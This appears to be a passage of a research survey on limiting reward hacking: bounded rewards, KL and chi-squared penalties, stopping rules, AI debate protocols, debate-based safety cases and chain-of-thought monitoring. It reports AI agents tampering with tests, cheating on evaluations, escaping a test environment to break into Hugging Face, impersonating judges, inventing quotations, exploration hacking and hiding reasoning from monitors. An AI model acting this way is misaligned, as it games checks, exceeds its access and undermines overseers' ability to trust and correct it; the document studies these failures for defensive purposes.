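With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, the average value is 0.8m, so optimisation helps. The average value always rises with m if the value varies more than the error does, but it can fall if the error varies more. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, it is −0.25m, so harder optimisation lowers the value even though both tails are light.

The other example has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the true value is small. As the threshold rises, the average value falls to zero, the lowest it can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls this a strong Goodhart effect because optimisation does harm. In a weak Goodhart effect, optimisation is merely useless. Surprisingly, the value falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. A developer therefore needs to know how the errors relate to the true value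 as well as how large they can get.

### Bounding the reward and testing its tails

The heavy-tail theorem implies a design constraint that the reward should be bounded, or at least light-tailed. A score between −1 and 1 cannot be heavy-tailed, so clipping every score to that range rules out the failure the theorem describes. Researchers who train systems to play Atari games already clip changes in the game score this way.

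The bound must apply to the reward for each response, not to the average. If a developer instead passes the average reward through a function that levels off, a policy whose average is near the ceiling can improve its objective only by reducing its KL divergence from the base model. Rare, extreme errors in the reward keep the average high with almost no divergence, so every near-optimal policy has about the same true value as the base model.

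Bounds also make a small KL divergence more informative. If the true value also lies between −1 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that a policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 can lower the average value by at most 0.2. At a KL divergence of 2, the inequality no longer limits the loss.

However, clipping can also create errors. Kwa and colleagues point out that financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

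A developer who leaves the reward unbounded can use a monitor to test its tails. The theorem concerns the base model's rewards, so the developer can run the test before training and, if the reward fails, clip it or train a new reward model.

In 2024, the researchers tested two small open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 chatbot responses. The smaller model's scores looked light-tailed, as did the larger model's scores for the chatbot responses. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13.

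Samples of 16,000 rewards provide little evidence about very rare errors. If the probability of a reward exceeding t were 1/t³, the largest reward in such a sample would typically be about 25, but the theorem depends on rewards in the thousands or millions. A light-tailed reward is also only indirect evidence of a light-tailed error.

More seriously, a tail test does not check whether a reward model's errors are independent of the true value. In a 2023 experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising against a reward model eventually lowered true performance. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depended on the true value. Optimising against a reward model could therefore lower true performance even if the model passes every tail test.

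### Why the true reward rises and then falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall with geometry. A policy's occupancy measure is a list of numbers, one for each state-action pair, so it is a point in a high-dimensional space. The points that policies can reach form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's expected reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction. Training moves the point in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, then along that face.

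A person crossing a walled field wants to go north but follows a compass bearing 60° east of north. At first, each metre walked takes them half a metre north. Then they reach a wall that runs from northwest to southeast, and turn southeast along it. Each metre walked still brings 0.26 metres of progress along the bearing, but now takes them 0.71 metres south.

If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, and training starts inside the solid, the true reward rises at first. Each time the training path hits a new face, it turns further from the proxy's direction, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as training goes on. A fall is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is smaller.

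### When to stop

This geometry leads to a stopping rule. Suppose the developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, and that the proxy has size 1. A training step at an angle φ to the proxy raises it by cos φ per unit moved. In the worst case, the true reward is at an angle of φ + θ to the step. If this is more than 90°, which happens exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ, the step may lower the true reward. The developer therefore stops training once the proxy rises by less than sin θ per unit moved.

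For a proxy of any size, the rule is to stop at the first policy πᵢ for which

[J(πᵢ₊₁) − J(πᵢ)] / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ × ‖MR‖.

Here J is the expected proxy reward and η is the occupancy measure, so the left side is the proxy gain per unit of change in occupancy. R is the proxy reward, and M is a projection that removes any part of R that no policy can affect, such as a constant added to every score.

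Suppose the projected reward has size 1 and θ is 30°, so the threshold is 0.5. If three successive steps have gains of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the developer should stop after the second. The steps make angles of about 26°, 46° and 66° with the proxy, so their angles with the true reward could be as large as 56°, 76° and 96°. Only the third step could lower the true reward, because only its angle could exceed 90°. The developer has to try that step to measure its gain, and then restores the previous checkpoint.

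Implementations of the rule should use this formula, the paper's Corollary 1, because the inequality in the pseudocode appears to be reversed.

### What the rule costs

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds: grids, a cliff to avoid, branching trees and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. They chose a true reward and blended it with a random one to make proxies of varying accuracy. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs, and applying the rule prevented all of these drops.

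But stopping early also lost 10% to 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The rule stops training as soon as any true reward consistent with θ might fall, even if most of them would still rise. Without the rule, about four runs in five had no drop, so stopping those runs early could only lose reward. The researchers recommend the rule where avoiding a drop is essential. In a competitive market, a developer that stopped early would lose this reward while its rivals kept training.

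If θ is set smaller than the true angle, the rule may give no protection. Suppose the true angle is 60° but the developer uses 30°. A step with a gain of 0.6 passes the threshold of 0.5, although it could be at 113° to the true reward and lower it by 0.39 per unit moved. The proxy would still be rising, so the developer would see nothing wrong. If θ is set too large, the rule is safe but stops training earlier than necessary. With θ at 60°, the threshold is 0.87, so training in the earlier example would stop after the first step.

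The other assumption is that the optimiser is concave, meaning that the gain per unit of change shrinks as training goes on. If this holds, the rule picks the policy with the best worst case along the training path. Without concavity, the gains from three steps might be 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. The rule would stop after the first step and miss the third, but it would never accept a step that could lower the true reward. Concavity therefore needs less monitoring than the bound on θ.

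In the experiments, the researchers knew θ because they had chosen the true reward. They suggest that developers could estimate it from the way they trained the reward model, or by comparing the proxy with expert judgement. This would be hard for a language model because the angle depends on rewards in all possible states, including ones the model rarely or never reaches, so expert ratings of typical responses cannot establish an upper bound on it. Developers would also have to estimate occupancy over an enormous number of possible texts.

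### Correlation with the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r above zero in the states and actions that the base policy visits. This assumption is easier to check, because a developer can estimate r by sampling the base policy's behaviour and asking experts to rate it.

They measure change with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between occupancy measures. This is the average, over what the new policy does, of μ/μ₀ − 1, where μ and μ₀ are the new and base occupancies of each state and action. If G is the gain in the proxy reward and both rewards are in units of their standard deviations under the base policy, the true reward rises by at least

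(G − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r.

Suppose r is 0.8 and training has raised the proxy by 0.4 standard deviations. If χ² is 0.25, the true reward has risen by at least 0.125 standard deviations. If χ² is 1, the true reward may have fallen by as much as 0.25 standard deviations.

This test is close to the stopping rule. A correlation r is the cosine of an angle, so √(1 − r²) is the sine of that angle. The true reward is sure to have risen if the proxy gain divided by √χ² is more than this sine. Unlike the stopping rule, the test compares the policy with the base policy instead of the previous step, and gives more weight to the states the base policy visits often.

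The χ² divergence also penalises rare, extreme behaviour far more than KL divergence does. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy raised the probability of a response from one in a billion to one in a hundred, which gives a KL divergence of 0.15 but a χ² divergence of about 100,000. The theorem gives no guarantee if the new policy visits a state that the base policy never visits.

The researchers trained policies in five simulated settings, penalising changes in either the policy's actions or its occupancy. The table shows the true reward for each, where higher is better.

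| Setting | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than the base policy. The occupancy penalty did best in all five settings, but for the chatbot its lead was within the variation between runs. The chatbot gives only one reply, so its actions don't affect any later states, and its two columns differ only in the type of divergence. For the diabetes patient, the penalty on actions did not improve on the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement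 in general, which is a concern for language models that work as agents over many steps.

These figures are for the best penalty strength in each setting, which the researchers found using the true reward. A developer who could measure the true reward that well would have less need for a proxy. The researchers also had to estimate the occupancy divergence with a second neural network, and the theorem does not cover that network's errors.

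### KL penalties in current training

KL penalties are still standard in descriptions of training on human feedback, including in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They are used less consistently in newer training that teaches models to reason by rewarding answers a program can check. Dymetman reports in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that GRPO, the dominant algorithm for this training, includes a KL penalty, but that some recent work drops it as too conservative for long chains of thought.

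Other research keeps the penalty but changes how it is applied. *FG-ExPO* (2026) makes it weaker on problems the model finds hard and stronger on easy ones. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes resetting the reference model, so that the penalty measures distance from a recent version of the policy instead of the original. If each round of training reaches the best policy, the fifth round has the same optimum as a single round with a penalty one-fifth as strong. Resetting worked better than just using a weaker penalty, but the policy can still move far from the original model over many rounds.

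In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the KL penalty made GRPO collapse in small experiments where the reward came only at the end of a task. The penalty was for diverging from the version of the policy that had generated the latest training data. It kept training stable but did not keep the policy close to a trusted starting point. A design constraint on KL divergence therefore has to specify the reference model as well as the limit.

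It is not public whether the most capable models are trained with such a penalty. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) notes that the developers of these models keep their training recipes proprietary.

### Pass-or-fail rewards

A reward of 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing cannot be heavy-tailed, so it automatically meets the first design constraint, but it can still be wrong. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that such tests check only outcomes, so a model can earn the reward by guessing, inventing its reasoning or rewriting the tests. The error is then largest when the true value is lowest, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's harmful example.

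A pass-or-fail reward also doesn't determine which passing answers a model should give. Dymetman shows that without a KL penalty, any policy that always passes is equally good, including one that gives the same answer every time. As the penalty's weight shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches the base model restricted to answers that pass.

Suppose a base model solves a coding task honestly 19% of the time, tampers with the tests 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. Restricted to passing answers, it would solve the task honestly 95% of the time and tamper 5% of the time. A KL penalty with weight β favours keeping this ratio, so some cheating remains. A policy that always tampered would have a KL divergence larger by about 3, which would increase its penalty by 3β. *Target Policy Optimization* uses values of β from 0.04 down to 0.001, so the increase would range from 0.12 down to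 0.003, compared with a reward of 1 for passing. At the lowest value, the penalty would do little to favour honest solutions over tampering.

Real networks may not be able to represent this ideal policy exactly, and Dymetman argues that a weak penalty then pushes them towards a few passing answers. In a toy example with three passing answers, one policy passes 93% of the time and keeps the three in nearly the right proportions. Another passes 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. When β is below about 0.06, the second policy scores higher, and nothing in the reward ensures that the answer it favours is honest.

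Çağatan and Zhao found that the gap between proxy and goal grew during training. They turned a set of simple grid games into text and trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward, while tracking a hidden score that measured what the designers wanted. Training raised the visible reward but did not improve the hidden score, and sometimes lowered it. The models settled on strategies that earned reward early, before they discovered safer ones. Larger models, different prompts and more encouragement to explore did not solve the problem.

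### How often agents cheat now

Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the intended task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) that every model it checked tried to cheat on some of its cybersecurity tests. The rates ranged from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report (茄子, 2026). These are minimum figures, because the automated monitor may have missed some cases. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal.

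A configuration error made one of the institute's tests impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. Also in July, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes that incident as a prominent case of reward hacking.

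The newest models from some developers cheat much less. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. All these models faced the same scenarios, so the spread suggests that developers can reduce cheating substantially even without a theorem, though we can't tell from these figures which training choices were responsible.

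Measured rates also depend heavily on the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the passes. Many models searched the internet for published solutions. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned of automatic failure, cut the overall tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but made four models cheat more.

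A developer could use such a test as a release check by setting a maximum cheating rate and retraining any model that exceeds it. The result would not supply the θ required by the stopping rule, because it measures cheating only in the situations tested. Even at a rate of 0.8%, a model that handled a million similar tasks a day would cheat on 8,000 of them.

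## Debate rules that reject fragile arguments

In many kinds of training, the reward comes from a judge, either a person or another model. Judging gets harder as the work gets longer and more complex, and a judge who cannot follow it will reward some bad work. One proposed remedy is AI debate, in which two models argue before a judge with less ability or less time, and training rewards the winner. Designers have to find rules that make honesty the best way to win.

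In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that writes a large change to a program. A second model claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces through the function to defend it. The second disputes one step, a call to a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A human can settle this by checking which version the company runs, without reading the rest of the code.

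A debate like this is recursive, because each round breaks a claim into smaller subclaims and continues with only one of them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, proved that it lets a limited judge settle extremely complex questions if both debaters have unlimited computing power. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit of about a million logic gates can compute the answer, a judge can decide the debate by inspecting at most 23 bits of it.

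### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters have limited computing power, which lets a dishonest debater hide a flaw in an argument. An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find in a feasible amount of time, even if both know it exists.

Suppose a number x is the product of two very large primes, and one debater, Alice, claims that x is prime. Both debaters know from a quick test that x has factors, but no known method can find them in feasible time. Alice splits the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, knows this is false for at least one range, but he has to guess which. When he picks a range, Alice splits it into ten more. If one range in ten contains a factor each time, the chance that Bob's range still contains a factor after five rounds is one in 100,000.

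This is a known failure condition for recursive debate, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments emerged naturally in earlier experiments. One solution is to give up recursion and make the debater write out the whole argument in steps a human could check. In the programming example, the first model would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. That protects the judge but loses the main advantage of debate, which is that nobody has to write out or examine the whole argument.

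### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a different solution that doesn't require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability of each combination of answers. Alice then picks the subclaim where she thinks Bob's estimate is furthest from the truth, and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a subclaim that a human can judge. Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's error, but she earns it only if she gets the direction of the error right.

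In the prime-number example, Bob can estimate that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, and that each is equally likely to be the one. This fits his view that x is not prime, but it gives each of Alice's subclaims a 90% chance of being true. Alice cannot find the false subclaim either, so she will probably pick a range that contains no factor, where Bob's estimate is wrong by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01, so she gains almost nothing by hiding it.

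Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward low if she is dishonest. He needs more computation than she does, by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This term is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so the method suits debates with few subclaims per round. The proof uses the true answers to construct Bob's strategy. Developers won't have those answers, so they depend on training to find a good enough strategy for Bob.

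An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable. A breakdown of a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. For example, a conclusion that needs all of ten subclaims to be true has ρ = 10. If each is wrong 1% of the time and no two are ever wrong together, the conclusion is wrong 10% of the time. Without stability, a dishonest Bob could make many small errors that together overturn a true conclusion, and Alice would gain too little from any one of them.

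Stability matters for usefulness but not for safety. If Alice's argument is false, Bob can win on average whether or not it is stable. If her argument is true but unstable, she may lose, and the developer misses a correct answer.

The 2025 version of the main theorem contained an error because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision, which they co-authored, instead limits each subclaim's overall probability of error. A monitor built for the original condition would have been checking the wrong condition.

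### Making fragility a losing move

Three months later, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, turned stability into a rule of the game:

1. Alice answers the question, breaks it into q subclaims and says which of them are true. Her answers must imply her conclusion under a formula that everyone accepted beforehand, such as a majority vote.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. If the sensitivity is above a set limit, Alice loses.
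3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate moves on to it.
4. After d rounds, a human judges the subclaim that is left. Alice loses if her answer to it is wrong.

Suppose an AI agent has written a social science paper that relies on a statistical assumption. The debaters agree to accept the assumption if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. One debater, Alice, says 66 do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 subclaims are false. Checking one of the 66 at random would find a false subclaim with probability at least 17/66, or about one in four. Checking ten different ones would find at least one false subclaim at least 96% of the time.

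If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single false subclaim may be enough to reverse the result. One check has a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, and ten checks have only a 1 in 5 chance. The table shows how these chances change with the number of papers she names.

| Papers Alice names | Fewest that are false if her conclusion is wrong | Sensitivity, ρ | Chance that one check finds a false one |
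|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 39% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 18% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

The sensitivity in the table is the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. Bob calculates it by giving each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of the weights is ρ. When Alice names 66 papers, any 17 errors among them would overturn the majority, so Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and the rest zero. The sum is 66/17, or about 3.9.

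Bob then picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. Any set of errors large enough to matter has a total weight of at least 1, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. He needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but he does not need to be able to tell which ones are false. Working out that dependence can still be a lot of work, because the number of sets to consider can grow exponentially with the number of subclaims. A majority vote avoids this problem because all the papers count equally.

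This ρ is the same number as in the definition of stability, so the new rule accepts the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate. Unlike in prover-estimator debate, Bob can calculate ρ from what Alice has said and enforce the limit during the debate.

### What the rule guarantees

Li, Xun and colleagues prove two main results about the game, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest Alice with a correct answer always wins, whatever Bob does, if she can find a breakdown that stays within the limit at every step and can answer every subclaim in it. Soundness means that if Alice's answer is wrong and Bob follows the rules, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever she does. This is because a false conclusion requires some false subclaims, and Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one in each of the d rounds.

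With a limit of 4 and five rounds, a single debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 (4^5) chance of catching a wrong answer. Checking every branch of a breakdown into 99 subclaims would take 99^5, or about 9.5 billion, human judgements. Debate requires far fewer, but to catch a wrong answer with 95% probability, the developer would still have to run about 3,070 debates on the same question, each ending in a human judgement. Training requires less certainty about each question, since Alice only has to lose often enough that dishonesty doesn't benefit her.

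The guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate in two ways. It covers each question, while the older guarantee covers only the average over many questions. Honest play is also a good strategy for Bob whatever strategy Alice uses. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in a complicated way, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice.

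The designers have to limit the number of rounds as well as ρ, because a limit on ρ alone would not stop obfuscated arguments. In the prime-number example, Alice's conclusion fails if any range contains a factor, so ten ranges give a sensitivity of 10 and she loses at once. But she could use four ranges at a time and stay within a limit of 4. For a 600-digit number, she would then need about a thousand rounds to reach a single number that a human could check.

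The rule can also penalise honesty when the evidence is weak. Suppose 60 of the 99 papers support the assumption. If Alice reports 60, her sensitivity is about 5.5 and she loses. If she claims 66, six of her subclaims are false, but a single check has only a 9% chance of exposing her. Soundness does not cover this lie because her overall conclusion is correct. Raising the limit to 6 would let her report 60, but the guaranteed chance of catching a wrong answer in five rounds would fall from one in 1,024 to one in 7,776.

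### Why a better rule would need a new assumption

Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better under their assumptions. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any checker that is right with probability 1 − e needs at least (1 − 2e)ρ^d human judgements. For a 5% error rate with ρ = 4 and five rounds (d = 5), the minimum is 922 judgements. The limit applies even to a checker that has the whole breakdown and help from an honest Bob.

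This proof treats human judgement as a black box. The debaters and the judge can ask a person questions and get answers, but they know nothing about how the person arrives at them. The proof also assumes that all the final questions are different. Proofs about computer programs can get around such limits by examining the program's code, but human judgement has no equivalent of code to examine.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses one model instead of two debaters. Its method works if the human answers have a special algebraic structure, or if the result stays the same when a small fraction of them are wrong. The second condition is a stricter kind of stability. For example, if at least an eighth of the answers must be wrong to overturn a result, its sensitivity is at most 8. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes an experiment with a single model on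 50 images that the researchers selected to meet this condition. The experiment shows that the method can work when the condition holds, but not how often real tasks meet it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stable arguments to be common where people weigh many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in medicine or law. But one wrong step can ruin a mathematical proof, so they suggest having debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and using debate for the rest. The UK AI Security Institute warns that researchers may be unable to prove that their methods are stable, and asks for experiments on how small changes in the inputs affect the results.

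Even a stable argument depends on the formula that connects the subclaims to the conclusion. In the 99-paper example, everyone accepted that the question should be decided by the majority of papers. If most of the field shares a mistaken assumption, Alice can report every paper correctly and still win with a false conclusion.

### A safety case based on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out how a developer could use debate to argue that a system is safe. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in a sealed data centre for about 12 hours at a time, doing work that would take a person one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and then the staff reset the data centre.

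The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could gain much by switching to any other strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low after deployment because training continues.
4. The agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

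The table shows which of the assumptions behind these claims a developer could turn into a rule or a monitor.

| Assumption | Can a rule enforce it? | Can a monitor check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments are stable | Yes, with a limit on ρ | Yes, Bob calculates ρ in every round |
| The debaters have explored enough | **No** | **Not yet** |
| Human input is reliable | Only partly, by excluding questions that people judge badly | Only on questions with known answers |
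| Online training continues | Yes, the developer controls the schedule | Yes, from the training records |
| Stakes are low | Partly, by restricting what the agent can do | Not directly, because it depends on estimates of possible harm |

### Exploration guarantees

Reinforcement learning strengthens only the behaviour that a model tries. If a debater never tries a strategy that would earn more reward, training can settle before it reaches the equilibrium in the first claim. A model might also avoid such strategies on purpose to influence what it learns, which researchers call exploration hacking. An exploration guarantee would be evidence that a model is not missing much reward by leaving better strategies untried.

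Buhl and colleagues call the lack of such guarantees a major gap. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) has since formally defined the problem, but researchers do not yet seem to have a method that rules it out.

Researchers can at least check whether both debaters have stopped improving. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both sides of a debate about mathematics problems. It proposed solutions as Alice and criticised them as Bob, and a smaller model judged. The researchers then matched versions of Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier or later in training. Alice improved against a fixed Bob for about the first 40% of training, and Bob improved against a fixed Alice for about the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently. This suggests that learning had settled, but both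 players could have settled on mediocre strategies.

Alice's average payoff in prover-estimator debate is another possible monitor, because it should reach a known threshold if training has succeeded. But it is informative only if Bob is playing well, since a weak Bob could let a dishonest Alice reach the threshold too. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, the threshold is only 1/4,096 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the developer would also have to measure the average very precisely.

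### Reliable judges

The proofs assume that the final judgement is correct. Random mistakes should average out over training, but debaters can learn to exploit systematic ones. People could not judge every debate, so Buhl and colleagues also expect to train a model to imitate human judges, and that model could add its own errors.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human and weaker AI judges on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements. Human judges chose the correct statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards, which is 7.6 points better than guessing. Hearing from a single expert model instead did not help them. These judges also had to assess a whole debate, whereas in the theory a judge assesses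 one small subclaim.

Debate helped some AI judges and may have misled others. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall may be due to chance. Using several judges may not solve this problem. A weighted vote raised people's accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no voting or discussion method significantly improved the accuracy of groups of AI judges. When similar AI judges discussed a case, those in the minority gave up their answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

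In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) identify a two-part condition for debate to help, which developers can test in advance. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both parts held for three of the five pairs of models they tested on programming and logic problems. For those three pairs, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with hearing only from the model that proposed the answer. It made no clear difference for the other two. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the test is easy to run wherever the right answers are known.

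Training puts more pressure on a judge than a single debate does. When Kenton and colleagues trained Alice without a critic, she learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 60% of the way through training, she did so in almost every answer. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob as a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. It also stayed near its peak, which matters more because a developer without the right answers would not know when to stop training.

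However, this worked only after the researchers limited the length of Bob's criticisms. In early runs, he won almost every debate because the judge favoured his long answers. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left him less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrict them. The word limit is a design constraint found by experiment, and no theorem shows that it would work for another judge. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and bluffed even within the limit.

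None of these experiments used the sensitivity rule. They also relied on questions with known answers, and Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when a question has no clear right answer.

### Online training and low stakes

In the safety case sketch, debates continue after deployment. The debaters argue about each of the agent's actions, and the developer retrains the agent at regular intervals. The developer can enforce the schedule and check that the agent has not disabled it. But retraining corrects only the errors that the judge notices. It may also make the agent more capable, which could let it cause harm with fewer bad actions.

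Online training corrects errors after they happen, so the sketch requires a low-stakes setting, where a few decisions cannot do much damage. More precisely, the greatest possible loss from one decision, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, must be small compared with everything at stake. The sealed data centre and regular resets help keep the stakes low. So does a final check, in which a version of the model debates the finished paper several times and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

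The developer also has to estimate how many bad actions it would take to sabotage the research. Suppose it would take 20, and the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an average error rate of 0.5%, or five errors per run. If the errors were independent, the chance of 20 or more in a run would be less than one in a million. But the agent could also average 0.5% by making no errors in three runs out of four and 20 in the fourth. The developer therefore needs a limit on errors within each run, or evidence that the agent cannot coordinate them.

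Buhl and colleagues accept that the argument is not strong with current techniques. They also doubt that the most dangerous superhuman systems will operate in low-stakes settings. When a single error could be catastrophic, retraining the agent afterwards would be too late.

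## Keeping reward away from a model's written reasoning

Most of the strongest language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text often reveals what a model is doing, including when it is cheating, so developers use other AI systems to read it and flag anything suspicious. To keep the text informative, OpenAI and Anthropic try to follow the design constraint that graders, the programs and models that compute the reward during reinforcement learning, must not see or score the chain of thought.

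This constraint is based on observation and argument rather than proof. Researchers have observed that a chain of thought usually reveals what a model is doing, and they have argued that this depends on certain conditions.

### When reasoning text is informative

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a chain of thought might provide such evidence.

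One condition is that the model needs to write its reasoning down. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, neural networks that process text through a stack of layers. Information moves up the stack as the network computes each token, and a result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it as a token and reads it in again. A network with 100 layers can therefore do roughly 100 steps in a row before it has to write something, so a task that takes thousands of sequential steps must leave traces in the text. Korbak and colleagues expect people to be able to read those traces, because models learn in pretraining to use words much as people do.

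The other condition is that training has not shaped the written reasoning to score well with a grader. When the reward depends only on the final answer, leaving a plan to cheat out of the reasoning does not raise a model's reward. If a grader also penalizes reasoning that looks bad, the model can get a higher reward by changing the text while behaving exactly as before.

Models also tend to write out their reasoning on tasks where they don't need to. This habit has helped researchers catch models exploiting flaws in their rewards, sometimes after writing phrases such as "Let's hack". Korbak and colleagues consider the habit less dependable than the need to reason in writing, and they do not know how much of the success so far depended on each.

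Even if both conditions hold, an innocent chain of thought does not prove that a model is safe. The text may omit some of the relevant reasoning, and some dangerous actions may take very little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend chain-of-thought monitoring as an extra layer of protection. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes the same view and describes monitorability as a capability that developers could easily lose.

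### Checking that graders cannot see the reasoning

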